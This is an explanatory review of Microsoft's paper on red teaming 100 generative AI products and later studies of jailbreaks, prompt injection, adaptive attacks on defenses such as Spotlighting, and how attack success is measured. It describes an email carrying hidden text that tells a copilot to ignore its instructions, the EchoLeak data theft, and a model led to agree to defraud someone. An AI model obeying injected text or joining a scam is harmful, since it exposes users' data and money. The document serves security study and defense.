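# Microsoft's "Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products": its claims and how they have held up

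## The Microsoft AI Red Team and its 2025 paper

AI red teaming means testing an AI system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user, to find out how it fails. The name dates from the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies (Ray, *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, 2024). Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for groups that attack their own employer's systems so that weaknesses can be fixed before an intruder finds them.

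Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. In January 2025, Blake Bullwinkel and 25 co-authors published *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, which draws eight lessons from the team's work. Its four most debated claims are that red teaming differs from benchmarking, that it still needs human judgment, that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that no one ever finishes securing an AI system.

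### From image classifiers to agents

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar founded the team with security specialists, and its first targets were classical machine learning models, which sort or score inputs, for example by labelling an email as spam. The usual attack on these models is evasion, a small change to the input that makes the model give the wrong answer. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team* (2025), Siva Kumar recalls that researchers had already made an image recogniser mistake a panda for a gibbon, but people in industry were unconcerned because they did not think it applied to their own systems. The team's mandate was to make AI systems fail by any means necessary and show that such attacks applied to industry's systems too.

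The team then got early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's large language model, before ChatGPT came out in 2022. According to Siva Kumar, the team's tools, taxonomy of failures and procedures all stopped working, and it more or less had to start again. A large language model takes in and produces free text, so an attacker is no longer trying to push it from one label to another. Besides criminals and foreign intelligence services, the team now also had to consider bored children with a foul sense of humour, and adults with bad intentions and no technical skill.

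Around the same time, another Microsoft researcher, Forough Poursabzi, was leading studies of harm that can occur without an attacker. Microsoft calls this responsible AI harm, meaning harmful content or treatment such as hate speech, stereotyping or bad advice to a person in distress. Ray writes that the two groups merged and took on a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist, among others. This is why the team's testers also play ordinary users, which a traditional red team has little reason to do.

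The red team works at two levels, the model and the system, as Microsoft explained in an August 2023 post on its methods. The model is the trained network, such as GPT-4, and the system is the whole product around it, including its filters, tools, data and servers. Microsoft gave the example of Bing Chat, the chatbot in its search engine, which dozens of experts had spent hundreds of hours probing before release. The Decoder's *Microsoft explains how it's red-teaming GPT-4 and other AI models* called this an odd example, given that Bing Chat produced abusive replies at launch and Microsoft soon had to limit the number of chats. This suggests that the hours spent testing are a poor guide to how safe the product was at release. The testers may have found the problem without it being fixed, since the red team passes its findings to a separate group that measures how serious they are, and others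 make the repairs.

The team most recently expanded its work to agents, AI systems that use tools such as a browser or a mailbox to carry out multi-step tasks. It began exploring how to test them in 2024, according to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), and published a taxonomy of agent failures in April 2025. Drawing on a year of attacking deployed agents, the team added seven categories in Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026).

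### What the lessons rest on

By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering more than 100 products. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* dates the earliest to 2021 and reports that 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins (add-ons that connect a model to another service) and 15% copilots (Microsoft's name for the assistants in its products). So about three quarters of the sample were products built around a model, and the lessons lean heavily towards whole systems.

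Tech Brew's *How Microsoft and Google use AI red teams to stress-test their system* (2022) reported that a project at either company typically ran for one and a half to three months. The pace has picked up since. Microsoft's 2025 transparency report gives a total of 67 operations for 2024 alone. Most of the paper's 80-odd operations therefore probably took place in the last ten months of the period it covers, which makes its evidence more recent than "since 2021" suggests. This is only an estimate, because the 67 include November and December, which fall outside that period, and the two totals may follow different counting rules. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the team ran more than 100 operations in 2025, which is more than the paper drew on in total.

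The paper doesn't say how many failures the team found, and it gives no success rates for any kind of attack. It does contain five case studies: a jailbreak of a model that reads images, a test of whether a language model could run scams, a look at how chatbots respond to people in distress, a study of gender stereotypes in generated pictures, and a software flaw in a video service. The authors write that simple attacks tend to do better in their experience, but nobody outside Microsoft can check how much better, or whether the five cases are typical. The authors described the lessons as "qualitative insights" in an abstract for NeurIPS 2024, a machine learning conference, and that description seems about right. The lessons are the considered opinions of people with unusual access, and they deserve the weight one would give to any experienced practitioner who has not published the underlying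 data.

In paraphrase, the eight lessons are:

1. Know what the system can do and where people use it.
2. An attacker can break an AI system without computing gradients.
3. Red teaming and safety benchmarking are different activities.
4. Automation lets a team cover more of the possible risks.
5. The human part of the work is crucial.
6. Responsible AI harms turn up everywhere and resist measurement.
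7. Language models amplify old security risks and add new ones.
8. Nobody will ever finish the work of securing AI systems.

The gradients in Lesson 2 are a model's internal derivatives. An attacker who has them can calculate an input that produces a chosen output. This was a standard approach in earlier research on image classifiers, including a well-known example in which small changes to a photo of a panda made a classifier label it a gibbon.

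### Five boxes for describing an attack

The team records its findings using a scheme it calls an ontology, which has five parts. The first is the system under test. The second is the actor, the person the tester is playing, who can be a criminal or someone who means no harm. The third is what security people call tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is a stage of the attack, such as getting in; a technique is the general method for that stage; a procedure is the particular steps. The fourth is the weakness that made the attack possible, and the fifth is the impact, or the damage that follows.

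The paper gives the example of a copilot that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message with hidden text telling the copilot to ignore its instructions and show a malicious link. This is prompt injection, in which a model reads material containing hidden instructions and follows them as if they came from its user. Microsoft calls it a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. Unlike a jailbreak, in which a user gets a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse, the attack in this example targets the user, who may never see the hidden text. It exploits the fact that language models struggle to tell instructions from data, because both reach the model as text.

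A weakness similar to the one in the example turned up in a real Microsoft product. The month the paper came out, the security firm Aim Labs reported a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to Microsoft, as Willison (2025) noted in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. A single crafted email could draw private data out of the assistant. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* that the attack got past the classifier Microsoft had built to catch cross-prompt injection. Unlike the scammer's link, it did not require the victim to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and had fixed it by June 2025, SecurityWeek reported in *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

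The fifth case study follows the same form, though it has almost nothing to do with language models. The team examined a service that used generative AI to process video and handled the files with an outdated version of FFmpeg, a free and widely used video program. That version had a well-known vulnerability, server-side request forgery. An attacker who uploaded a malicious video file could make the company's server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Since the server sits inside the network, it can reach internal resources that an outsider cannot, and the attacker could gain privileges that no user of the service should have.

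| | Email copilot | Video service |
|---|---|---|
| System | Assistant that summarises a user's messages | Generative AI application that processes video |
| Actor | Scammer | Malicious user of the service |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | Prompt injection by email | Upload of a malicious file |
| Weakness | The model confuses instructions with data | Outdated FFmpeg component |
| Impact | Theft of data or infection, depending on the link | Access to internal resources, higher privileges |

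The form has no field for how often an attack works. This hardly matters for the video service, because a server with the old component will generally fail the same way every time. But an attack on a generative model may fail once and succeed on the next try with the same input, as Microsoft itself pointed out in 2023. The form records an attack that works once in two attempts the same way as one that works once in a thousand.

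### Old flaws and new ones

The two cases explain Lesson 7. The weakness in the email copilot exists only because the product contains a language model, while the one in the video service would exist in any website that ran the same old component. A tester who only wrote prompts would never have found the second weakness. Siva Kumar told the trade magazine CRN, in *Microsoft Red Teaming Leader Says AI Threats Novel, But Solvable*, that traditional vulnerabilities "just don't disappear".

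An engineer can fix an outdated component by replacing it and checking the version number, but no such update exists for prompt injection. Although Microsoft could close the route that EchoLeak took, models can still treat data as instructions. After another year of tests on agents, the red team reported that hidden instructions in outside content remained its most reliable way to attack them.

Lesson 7 also claims that language models *amplify* existing risks, but the FFmpeg case is weaker support for this than it first appears, because it shows an old flaw surviving inside an AI product, not the AI making the flaw worse. Agents are better evidence. They hold passwords and can act on other systems, so an intruder who exploits an ordinary bug in the software around them can do more damage. Such security failures are common, and much of the carelessness behind them predates chatbots. In its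 2026 update, Microsoft counted 99 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities from 2025 in software for the Model Context Protocol, the common standard for connecting models to outside tools. It also cited an audit of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework, that found 512 vulnerabilities shortly after the launch in January 2026. Within a week, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking credentials.

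### Starting from the damage

A product can fail in all these ways, so a red team with a few weeks to spend needs some way of choosing where to look. In Lesson 1, the authors advise starting with impact, even though it is listed last. The team first decides what damage would matter in this product, then works backwards to the weaknesses that could lead to it and the people who might exploit them. A team that begins with its favourite attack will probably find that the attack works on something, but it may not find anything that the product's users need to worry about.

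Working backwards raises two further questions, the first of which is what the system can do. Larger models tend to contain more information about dangerous subjects, follow instructions more faithfully and process encoded text better, and attackers can exploit each of these traits. Siva Kumar even says that larger models are easier to jailbreak and that small ones are "surprisingly more immune" because they are worse at following instructions. This is the team's impression from its own tests, and the paper gives no figures to support it. It also suggests where testers should look, since a system whose small model resists jailbreaks may still be open to attack through an outdated video-processing library.

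The other question is where people use the system. Microsoft gives the example of a language model that invents facts. In a creative writing assistant this is at most a nuisance, and perhaps even welcome, but when the same model summarises patient records for a hospital, an invented fact could hurt someone. Testing the model alone could not distinguish the two situations, because the model and its weakness are the same in both. The risk from the email copilot likewise depends on its permissions. If it can only display text, a hidden instruction can at worst put something misleading on the screen, but if it can also send messages, the instruction could make it forward the user's mail to a stranger.

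### First reactions

Microsoft published the paper with an announcement that reduced the eight lessons to three takeaways for business leaders: generative AI amplifies existing security risks and adds new ones, humans are central to the work, and protection needs several layers. Schneier (2025), in *On Generative AI Security*, found the eight lessons "more useful" and reprinted them. Bruce Schneier is one of the best-known writers on computer security, but he did not explain his preference. A likely reason is that the takeaways leave out the most practical material, including the advice to begin with what a system can do and the warnings about gradients and benchmarks. One of Schneier's readers complained in a comment about the "level of banalities" in the longer list.

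Simon Willison, a software developer who had been writing about prompt injection for some time, highlighted Lesson 2 in a commentary also titled *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Willison, 2025). He noted that simple prompt attacks now matter more against language models than the methods the team had once used on classical models. He also pointed to a sentence that he considered the paper's key point, though he thought it was buried, which warns that a language model given untrusted input may produce any output. He concluded that developers should assume that anyone who controls more than a few sentences of a model's input can make it output anything, including commands to connected tools, and should design their software accordingly.

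## How red teaming differs from safety benchmarking

People often judge a language model's safety with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test inputs with a scoring rule, used to compare models on known kinds of harm. One example is Toxigen, a large dataset for testing how AI systems handle hate speech. If a model that reads untrusted text may produce anything, no benchmark can cover everything that might go wrong. At Microsoft, partner teams rather than the red team run benchmarks like Toxigen. In Lesson 3, Bullwinkel and colleagues explain why they keep the two jobs apart.

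### Harms nobody has listed yet

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can write test questions about it. A new model that can do things older ones couldn't may cause harms that no existing dataset covers. The red team's job is then to explore the new ability, identify any harms and build the first tests for them.

The paper's example is persuasion, which the team suspected the newest language models might be better at than earlier chatbots. They wanted to know what a scammer could do with one. In the second case study, testers got a model to agree to defraud someone and connected it to ordinary speech software, which gave them a working prototype of an automated scam that could hold a spoken conversation. A benchmark might have recorded whether the model refused to write a scam message, but it would probably not have shown how little else a criminal would need.

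The paper reports no trial of the prototype with real targets, though, so it is unclear how persuasive it was or whether it would have done better than a human scammer with a script. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes this complaint about red teaming in general, saying that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears and that reports rarely compare what people can do with the model to what they could already do with a web search.

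*Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* also argues, based on Lesson 1, that no single set of benchmarks can establish that a system is safe, because the same model can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) adds that most benchmarks for generative AI score one question and one answer at a time, so they miss the harm that often comes from what people do with the answers.

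Red teaming shares these limits unless testers are free to look for harms beyond a predefined list. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) points out that attackers, human or automated, who work from the developers' list will not find a harm the developers left off it. Gaikwad also found harms in a current open-weight model that surfaced in languages other than English and that English benchmarks missed.

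Bullwinkel and colleagues would keep benchmarks. They accept that a common dataset makes it easy to compare many models, while red teaming takes much more human effort. They also think each method can inform the other. Once a red team has discovered a harm, someone can build a test set for it, which developers can then run on every new model with little effort.

### Counting stereotypes

Some harms are hard to turn into a test set even after a red team has found them (Lesson 6). An engineer can usually find the cause of an ordinary security flaw and rate its severity. But when a chatbot gives a hateful reply, the tester can't tell why the model produced it, how often the same prompt would produce it, or which other prompts would have the same effect. People may also disagree about whether the reply is harmful.

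In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) call a risk "dissentive" if people disagree about its definition and severity, as they do with hate speech. They call a risk "consentive" if nearly everyone agrees that it is bad, as with a leak of private data. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, which are harder to score, and 19 only with consentive ones.

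"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" adds that the same harmful output is probably worse when an ordinary user runs into it by accident than when an attacker forces it. Most safety research assumes an attacker, but the paper's fourth case study has none. The team gave an image generator prompts that described people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying their gender. They ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the gender of the people in the pictures by hand.

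The paper prints four of these pictures but no counts, so a reader cannot tell whether the generator drew the boss as a man 30 times or all 50. Fifty pictures would have been enough to reveal a strong pattern. If the generator had chosen genders by coin toss, the share of men would have fallen between 36% and 64% in about 19 out of 20 sets of 50. Someone would still have had to decide whether the right share was half, the actual share of men among bosses, or something else, since that can't be determined by generating more pictures.

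The example is also odd for a team that says it does not do benchmarking, because a set of prompts that testers run 50 times each and label by hand is already close to a benchmark. It differs only in that the team wrote the prompts for this product and did not set out to rank it against others.

### What a clean score is worth

For common harms, a good benchmark result is strong evidence. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how strong for a model that gives no harmful replies to 520 test prompts, the number in the widely used AdvBench set. That result is (0.99 ÷ 0.995)^520 ≈ 0.07 times as likely if the model's true rate of harmful replies is 1% as it is if the rate is 0.5%, so it cuts the odds of the higher rate by a factor of about 14.

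If the choice is instead between 0.1% and 0.05%, the same calculation gives 0.77, which hardly changes the odds. The rarer the harm, the less we learn from a clean score. No benchmark of practical size is large enough for the rarest harms, some of which would also be the most catastrophic.

Kaur's conclusions about safety in use also depend on the test prompts resembling the inputs the model will receive in use. An attacker deliberately breaks that resemblance by searching for an input that works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) showed how much difference this makes. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Some defenses changed the prompt, some retrained the model, some filtered its input or output, and others relied on a check meant to be hidden from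 the attacker.

The reported attack success rate, the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, was originally near zero for most of these defenses. The original tests had mostly used fixed lists of known attacks or general-purpose attack programs that were not tailored to the defense. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which they adjusted to each defense. In each round, the attacker proposes an input, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and tries again. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defenses, and human contestants did better than the automated search.

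One of the 12 is Spotlighting. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed altering outside text, for example by marking or encoding it, so that the model can tell where the text came from, and reported that this significantly reduced attack success. Keegan Hines, Gary Lopez and Yonatan Zunger co-wrote both that paper and the later Microsoft paper.

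Nasr and colleagues tested Spotlighting on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent does office and travel tasks while text planted in its materials tries to divert it. They put the headline result at as low as 1% for the benchmark's fixed attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones. The detailed results, with four models from 2025 or earlier, are more mixed:

| Model | Fixed attack, no defense | Fixed attack, Spotlighting | Adaptive attack, no defense | Adaptive attack, Spotlighting |
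|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 28% | 100% | 99% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 1% | 96% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 0% | 75% | 47% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama whose developers had already trained it to resist prompt injection, so little of that result is due to Spotlighting. GPT-5 Mini is the exception to the general failure. The fixed attack never worked on it, and Spotlighting seems to have helped against the adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a bigger budget would succeed against it too, but they did not show this.

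This is a more serious problem for benchmarks than the one in Lesson 3. Bullwinkel and colleagues worry about harms that a benchmark leaves out, but these attackers kept AgentDojo's tasks and goals and changed only the attack text, so the benchmark already included all the harms. The experiment also makes the boundary between red teaming and benchmarking look less sharp than it does in the lesson's title, "AI red teaming is not safety benchmarking", because a tester can red team a system using a benchmark's goals.

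### Success rates that don't compare

Red teams that publish success rates also have a measurement problem, because a difference between two rates does not always show that one system is safer or one attack is better. Some of the best work on this problem comes from within Microsoft. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) sets out two conditions that together are enough to justify the comparison.

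They call one condition conceptual coherence, meaning that the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing. For example, it would be misleading to compare two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, even if both numbers were accurate. The other condition is measurement validity, which requires the test to measure what it is supposed to.

Their main example of incoherence is an earlier study of Llama 2 13B by Huang and colleagues, which reported 89% success for its own jailbreak and 31% for a well-known gradient-based attack. For each harmful request, the new method collected 392 responses under various settings and, in effect, counted a success if any of them was harmful. The older attack got one response. If a single try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is

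1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98.

So an attack that nearly always fails can score 98% if the tester is allowed to keep going.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how often a model gives harmful answers when requests are simply repeated, without a jailbreak. They took 160 requests from another jailbreak study and put each one to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, the model gave at least one answer that their judge counted as harmful. The original study had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on the same model. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result doesn't show how today's models would do. But it does suggest that researchers should check that a new jailbreak works better than repeating the plain request before they announce it.

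The same caution applies to the Spotlighting table. The fixed columns come from one standard attack text, while in the adaptive columns an attack counts as a success if any of up to 800 tries worked. Some of the gap between 1% and 99% must come from the extra tries, so the table doesn't show that adaptive attacks are 99 times as effective. The result still counts against the defense, because a real attacker can also try repeatedly.

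Validity can fail even when the number of tries is the same. Most studies use a program as the judge, and programs make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

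Suppose two systems each have a true rate of 0.5. On the first system's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16, so the measured rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46. On the second system's answers, the judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30, so the measured rate is 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60. The second system looks much worse, even though the two are equally vulnerable and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Reporting the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

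Automated judges can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on identical answers from two older Llama models. One judge, the HarmBench classifier, gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5% and 7.7%. A human annotator, one of the authors, found practically no difference, with 4.2% and 5.0%. The moderation tool had flagged many answers in which Llama 3 refused to help with bombs or other weapons, apparently because they mentioned the subject. The classifier had missed a lot of fake news and fake reviews. Only the moderation tool's gap was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but a paper that used just one of these judges could easily have named the wrong model as the safer one.

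The requests can also be faulty. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from the jailbreak study they had borrowed from and checked them against the OpenAI policy the requests were meant to violate. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was clearly fine for two. Lesson 6 describes this difficulty, which a precise-looking percentage hides.

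Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to show that a failure can happen. The voice scam and the video-service flaw in the Microsoft paper both qualify. The claim in Lesson 2 that simple attacks often work as well as gradient-based ones does not qualify, because it is a comparison and the paper gives no rates to support it.

### The charge of theater

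In early 2024, well before the Microsoft paper, Feffer and colleagues argued that treating red teaming as a cure for every AI risk came close to "security theater", a show of protection that mainly reassures the audience. They examined six public exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat. In all six, testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed, but none of the exercises led to a decision not to release the model. The organisations often said too little about repairs for outsiders to tell whether anyone had fixed the problems.

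Bullwinkel and colleagues cite this critique in their introduction and set out to answer some of the scepticism. They partly succeed by explaining how the team chooses its targets, whom it imitates and what it writes down. But Feffer and colleagues also wanted to know what happens after the test, and Bullwinkel and colleagues say little about that. Only the video case study describes a repair, in which engineers updated the faulty component and cut it off from the network. Repairs are the product teams' job, and the paper doesn't report how many findings led to a fix or whether any delayed a product, which are the facts that matter most in judging a charge of theater.

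The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not mean the risk is low. The result can depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attacks they run and whether the model has access to tools. Red teams also don't always use their freedom to look beyond a predefined list of risks. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) found that current practice tends towards risks that are easy to measure, matter to regulators or have already caused public controversy. A red team that works this way gives up its main advantage over a benchmark. Microsoft's work on the voice scam is a fair example of a team doing better.

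In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) object that testers concentrate on models and neglect the products, people and organisations around them. They cite the Microsoft paper to support their point that many approaches overlook how weaknesses appear in production systems. Microsoft's own testing went beyond models, since most of the products it tested were whole systems and one of its case studies hardly involves a model.

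Majumdar and colleagues also want organisations to pair red teaming with ordinary testing. Schwartz and colleagues suggest a way to do this, in which red teamers find the failures and field tests then show how often people encounter them in normal use. This would provide the kind of frequency figure that the image-generator study lacks.

The Microsoft paper leaves one part of Majumdar and colleagues' criticism unanswered. They think red teaming should begin before anything is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. All five of Microsoft's case studies start with a working system.

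## Human judgment and automation

Microsoft's red team eventually had more products than its members could test by hand, and each new product could fail in more ways than the last. In Lesson 4, Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend using software for the repetitive work. In Lesson 5, they warn against using it to remove people from the process. This advice is hard to argue with, but it doesn't specify which parts of the work need a person.

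### What PyRIT automates

The team's main tool is PyRIT, an open-source Python framework that Microsoft built for AI red teaming. A tester gives it a goal, such as getting a chatbot to produce a certain kind of harmful text. PyRIT can turn one starting prompt into many variations, run attacks in which one language model writes messages to another, and score the replies. To write the attacks, the team can use uncensored versions of powerful models such as GPT-4. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that such a tool can do harm as well as good, but they hope publishing it will help other organisations find their own weaknesses.

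Automation matters more for language models than for most software because the models' output is partly random. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a particular prompt 1% of the time. A tester who sends the prompt ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10). A 95% chance requires about 300 tries (1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95), which would take five hours by hand at one prompt a minute. A program can run them unattended, and its count of dangerous answers also gives an estimate of how often the failure occurs.

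But a person or a program still has to score the 300 replies, and automation saves much less time if the tester can't trust the program's scores.

### What the paper reserves for people

Bullwinkel and colleagues give three examples of work that needs people, and the first is subject expertise. They think a language model can judge simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech or explicit sexual content. They consider it less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and weapons of mass destruction, and in several operations they asked specialists to assess replies that neither the testers nor a model could evaluate. This makes sense, because it takes a specialist to tell whether instructions would work, and how dangerous they look may be misleading. They seem slightly overconfident about the simple cases, though, since Wan and colleagues later found a moderation tool flagging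 replies in which the model had refused to help.

Another example is cultural competence. Most AI research takes place in Western settings, and most safety tests are in English. The red team tested Microsoft's Phi-3.5 language models in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and English. The developers had done the later stage of training, including safety training, only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over "surprisingly well" to the other three languages.

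Much of the English safety training seems to have carried over to the three other languages, which is an odd result to put under a heading about the need for people. The paper gives no figures, and all three languages have plenty of text online for a model to learn from. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that people still need to test languages with less online text, and that harm may need a different definition in another political or cultural setting. A translated test can show whether a model still refuses a request on Microsoft's list, but not whether people in another country would have put different requests on the list.

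The last example is emotional intelligence, which the third case study illustrates. Testers held long conversations with chatbots while playing users in distress, including one who had lost a loved one, one who wanted mental health advice, and one who spoke of self-harm. The team is writing guidelines for such tests with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe scenarios to try, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort possible harms to the user by severity.

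The case study explains how the chatbots were tested but not how they performed. The guidelines also raise doubts about the claim that only people can do this work. Once experts have written down what a risky reply looks like and how serious it is, a developer can give the same document to an automated judge. The automated judge might do the job badly, but the paper doesn't compare its judgments with people's. A tester's reaction is also an imperfect guide, since an employee playing a bereaved person may not notice what would hurt someone who is actually grieving.

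Keeping people involved also has a drawback, because red teamers may read far more disturbing material than other people do. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that a team needs ways for them to step away and support for their mental health, but don't say how many of their own testers this has affected. This exposure is also a reason to automate more, because a program that sorted the replies first could spare testers some of the worst ones.

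### Who finds more attacks?

Lesson 5 combines three separate claims: people are better than programs at finding attacks, they are better at judging harm, and they have to decide what to test. The first claim is the easiest to check, and the results of two large studies from 2025 seem to conflict on it.

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 challenges on Crucible, a website for practising attacks on language models. In a typical challenge, the user tries to get a model to reveal a secret. The paper counted each user's work on each challenge as one case. Users solved 47.6% of the cases they worked on only by hand and 69.5% of those in which they used some automation, usually a script that sent prompts for them.

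The users chose their own methods, however, and people who can write a script and care enough about a puzzle to do so would probably do better than average anyway. Automated sessions also averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual ones. In one session, a user's script failed 613 times before it got private data out of a database. The researchers' first sorting rule also put every session with ten or fewer requests in the manual group, so someone who gave up on a puzzle after three tries would normally count as a failure of the manual method.

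Even so, self-selection may not explain the whole gap. If people had used scripts mainly on easy puzzles, the advantage should disappear within each puzzle, but automation did better on 25 of the 30. Only a handful of users automated anything on some of these puzzles, so the individual results mean little, but the overall pattern is fairly consistent.

The 69.5% success rate for automation also combines two groups. Of the 347 cases with any automation, 187 were hybrids, in which the user worked both by hand and with a script, and Mulla and colleagues counted these as automated. Users solved 63.1% of the hybrid cases and 76.9% of the purely automated ones, so including the hybrids lowered the overall rate. Yet Mulla and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is probably to combine human creativity with automated searching, as users did in the less successful hybrid cases. Perhaps people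 tend to switch methods when they get stuck, so that more of the hybrid cases were already going badly, but the data aren't enough to tell.

All seven authors work for Dreadnode, which built Crucible, so they have an interest in showing that the site's data is useful. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, including that they probably labelled some manual sessions as automated. They mention PyRIT as earlier work but do not discuss Microsoft's eight lessons.

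In the other study, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses. Besides their automated search, they ran a public contest with more than 500 participants and a first prize of $8,000. Both the search and the contest covered 29 of the same scenarios, each a combination of a model and a task, most with a defense added. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues do not cite the Microsoft paper, so their support for its view of human testers is independent.

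The 100% is the participants' combined score, though, since a scenario counted as a success if any of them broke it. The search had one run per scenario, with up to 800 queries and no restart if it got stuck. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

| Study | Attacker | Success rate |
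|---|---|---|
| Mulla and colleagues | One user working by hand | 47.6% |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user combining both methods | 63.1% |
| Mulla and colleagues | One user relying on scripts | 76.9% |
| Nasr and colleagues | One run of the automated search | 69% |
| Nasr and colleagues | Best person to attempt all 29 scenarios | 75% |
| Nasr and colleagues | All participants together | 100% |

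The two studies' rates can't be compared because the tasks were different, but the table shows why both results can hold. On Crucible, an ordinary user with a script did better than one without, while in the contest, hundreds of people together did better than one run of a program. A crowd needs only one member to have the right idea, and on the hardest targets very few did. In the contest's Spotlighting challenge, fewer than 1% of the entries against GPT-5 Mini worked.

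More runs would have helped the program too. If every run had an independent 69% chance in every scenario, at least one of four runs would succeed in 99% of scenarios (1 − 0.31^4 ≈ 0.99). The true figure would be lower because real scenarios vary in difficulty, but Nasr and colleagues expect that several runs would help significantly. They found that people needed fewer queries than the program, which may matter against a service that blocks suspicious users. These results suggest that a company relying on a small team should give its testers automation and still expect the public to find things they missed. They do not show that a human tester is generally better than a program at finding attacks.

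Neither study used a program that worked entirely without people. Someone wrote each script on Crucible, and Nasr and colleagues designed the search and edited the instructions for the model that proposed the attacks.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

That model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and automated searching has improved a great deal since then. Some of the clearest evidence comes from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel is relevant here, though it isn't an AI system, because the red team's job includes finding flaws in ordinary software, as in the video-service case.

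Microsoft's FORGE Lab searched the Linux kernel for bugs with a system codenamed MDASH, which uses several models as agents and was introduced in Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026). Some of the team had previously won a US government competition with a program that found and patched software bugs by itself. In *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, Zhang (2026) says the search led to 59 bug reports to the kernel's maintainers, 33 entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVEs) and 38 fixes that the maintainers accepted. The researchers also demonstrated eight ways for someone with an ordinary account on a machine to take full control of it.

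If each fix resolved one report, 21 of the 59 reports were still unfixed when Zhang wrote. Zhang discusses how difficult it was for the researchers to confirm the vulnerabilities the system found and then produce repairs that the maintainers would accept. Friesen (2026) drew the same lesson from the project in *An AI bug hunt leaves months of work for the security team*.

A week earlier, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* had shown that a program could do much of the checking as well. It describes a series of AI agents that look for flaws, confirm them, work out whether an attacker could use them and write patches. In one run, the agents confirmed and wrote patches for 948 flaws that would let a local user gain full control. The run cost $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 per flaw. At that scale, it's hard to argue that people are better at finding this kind of flaw.

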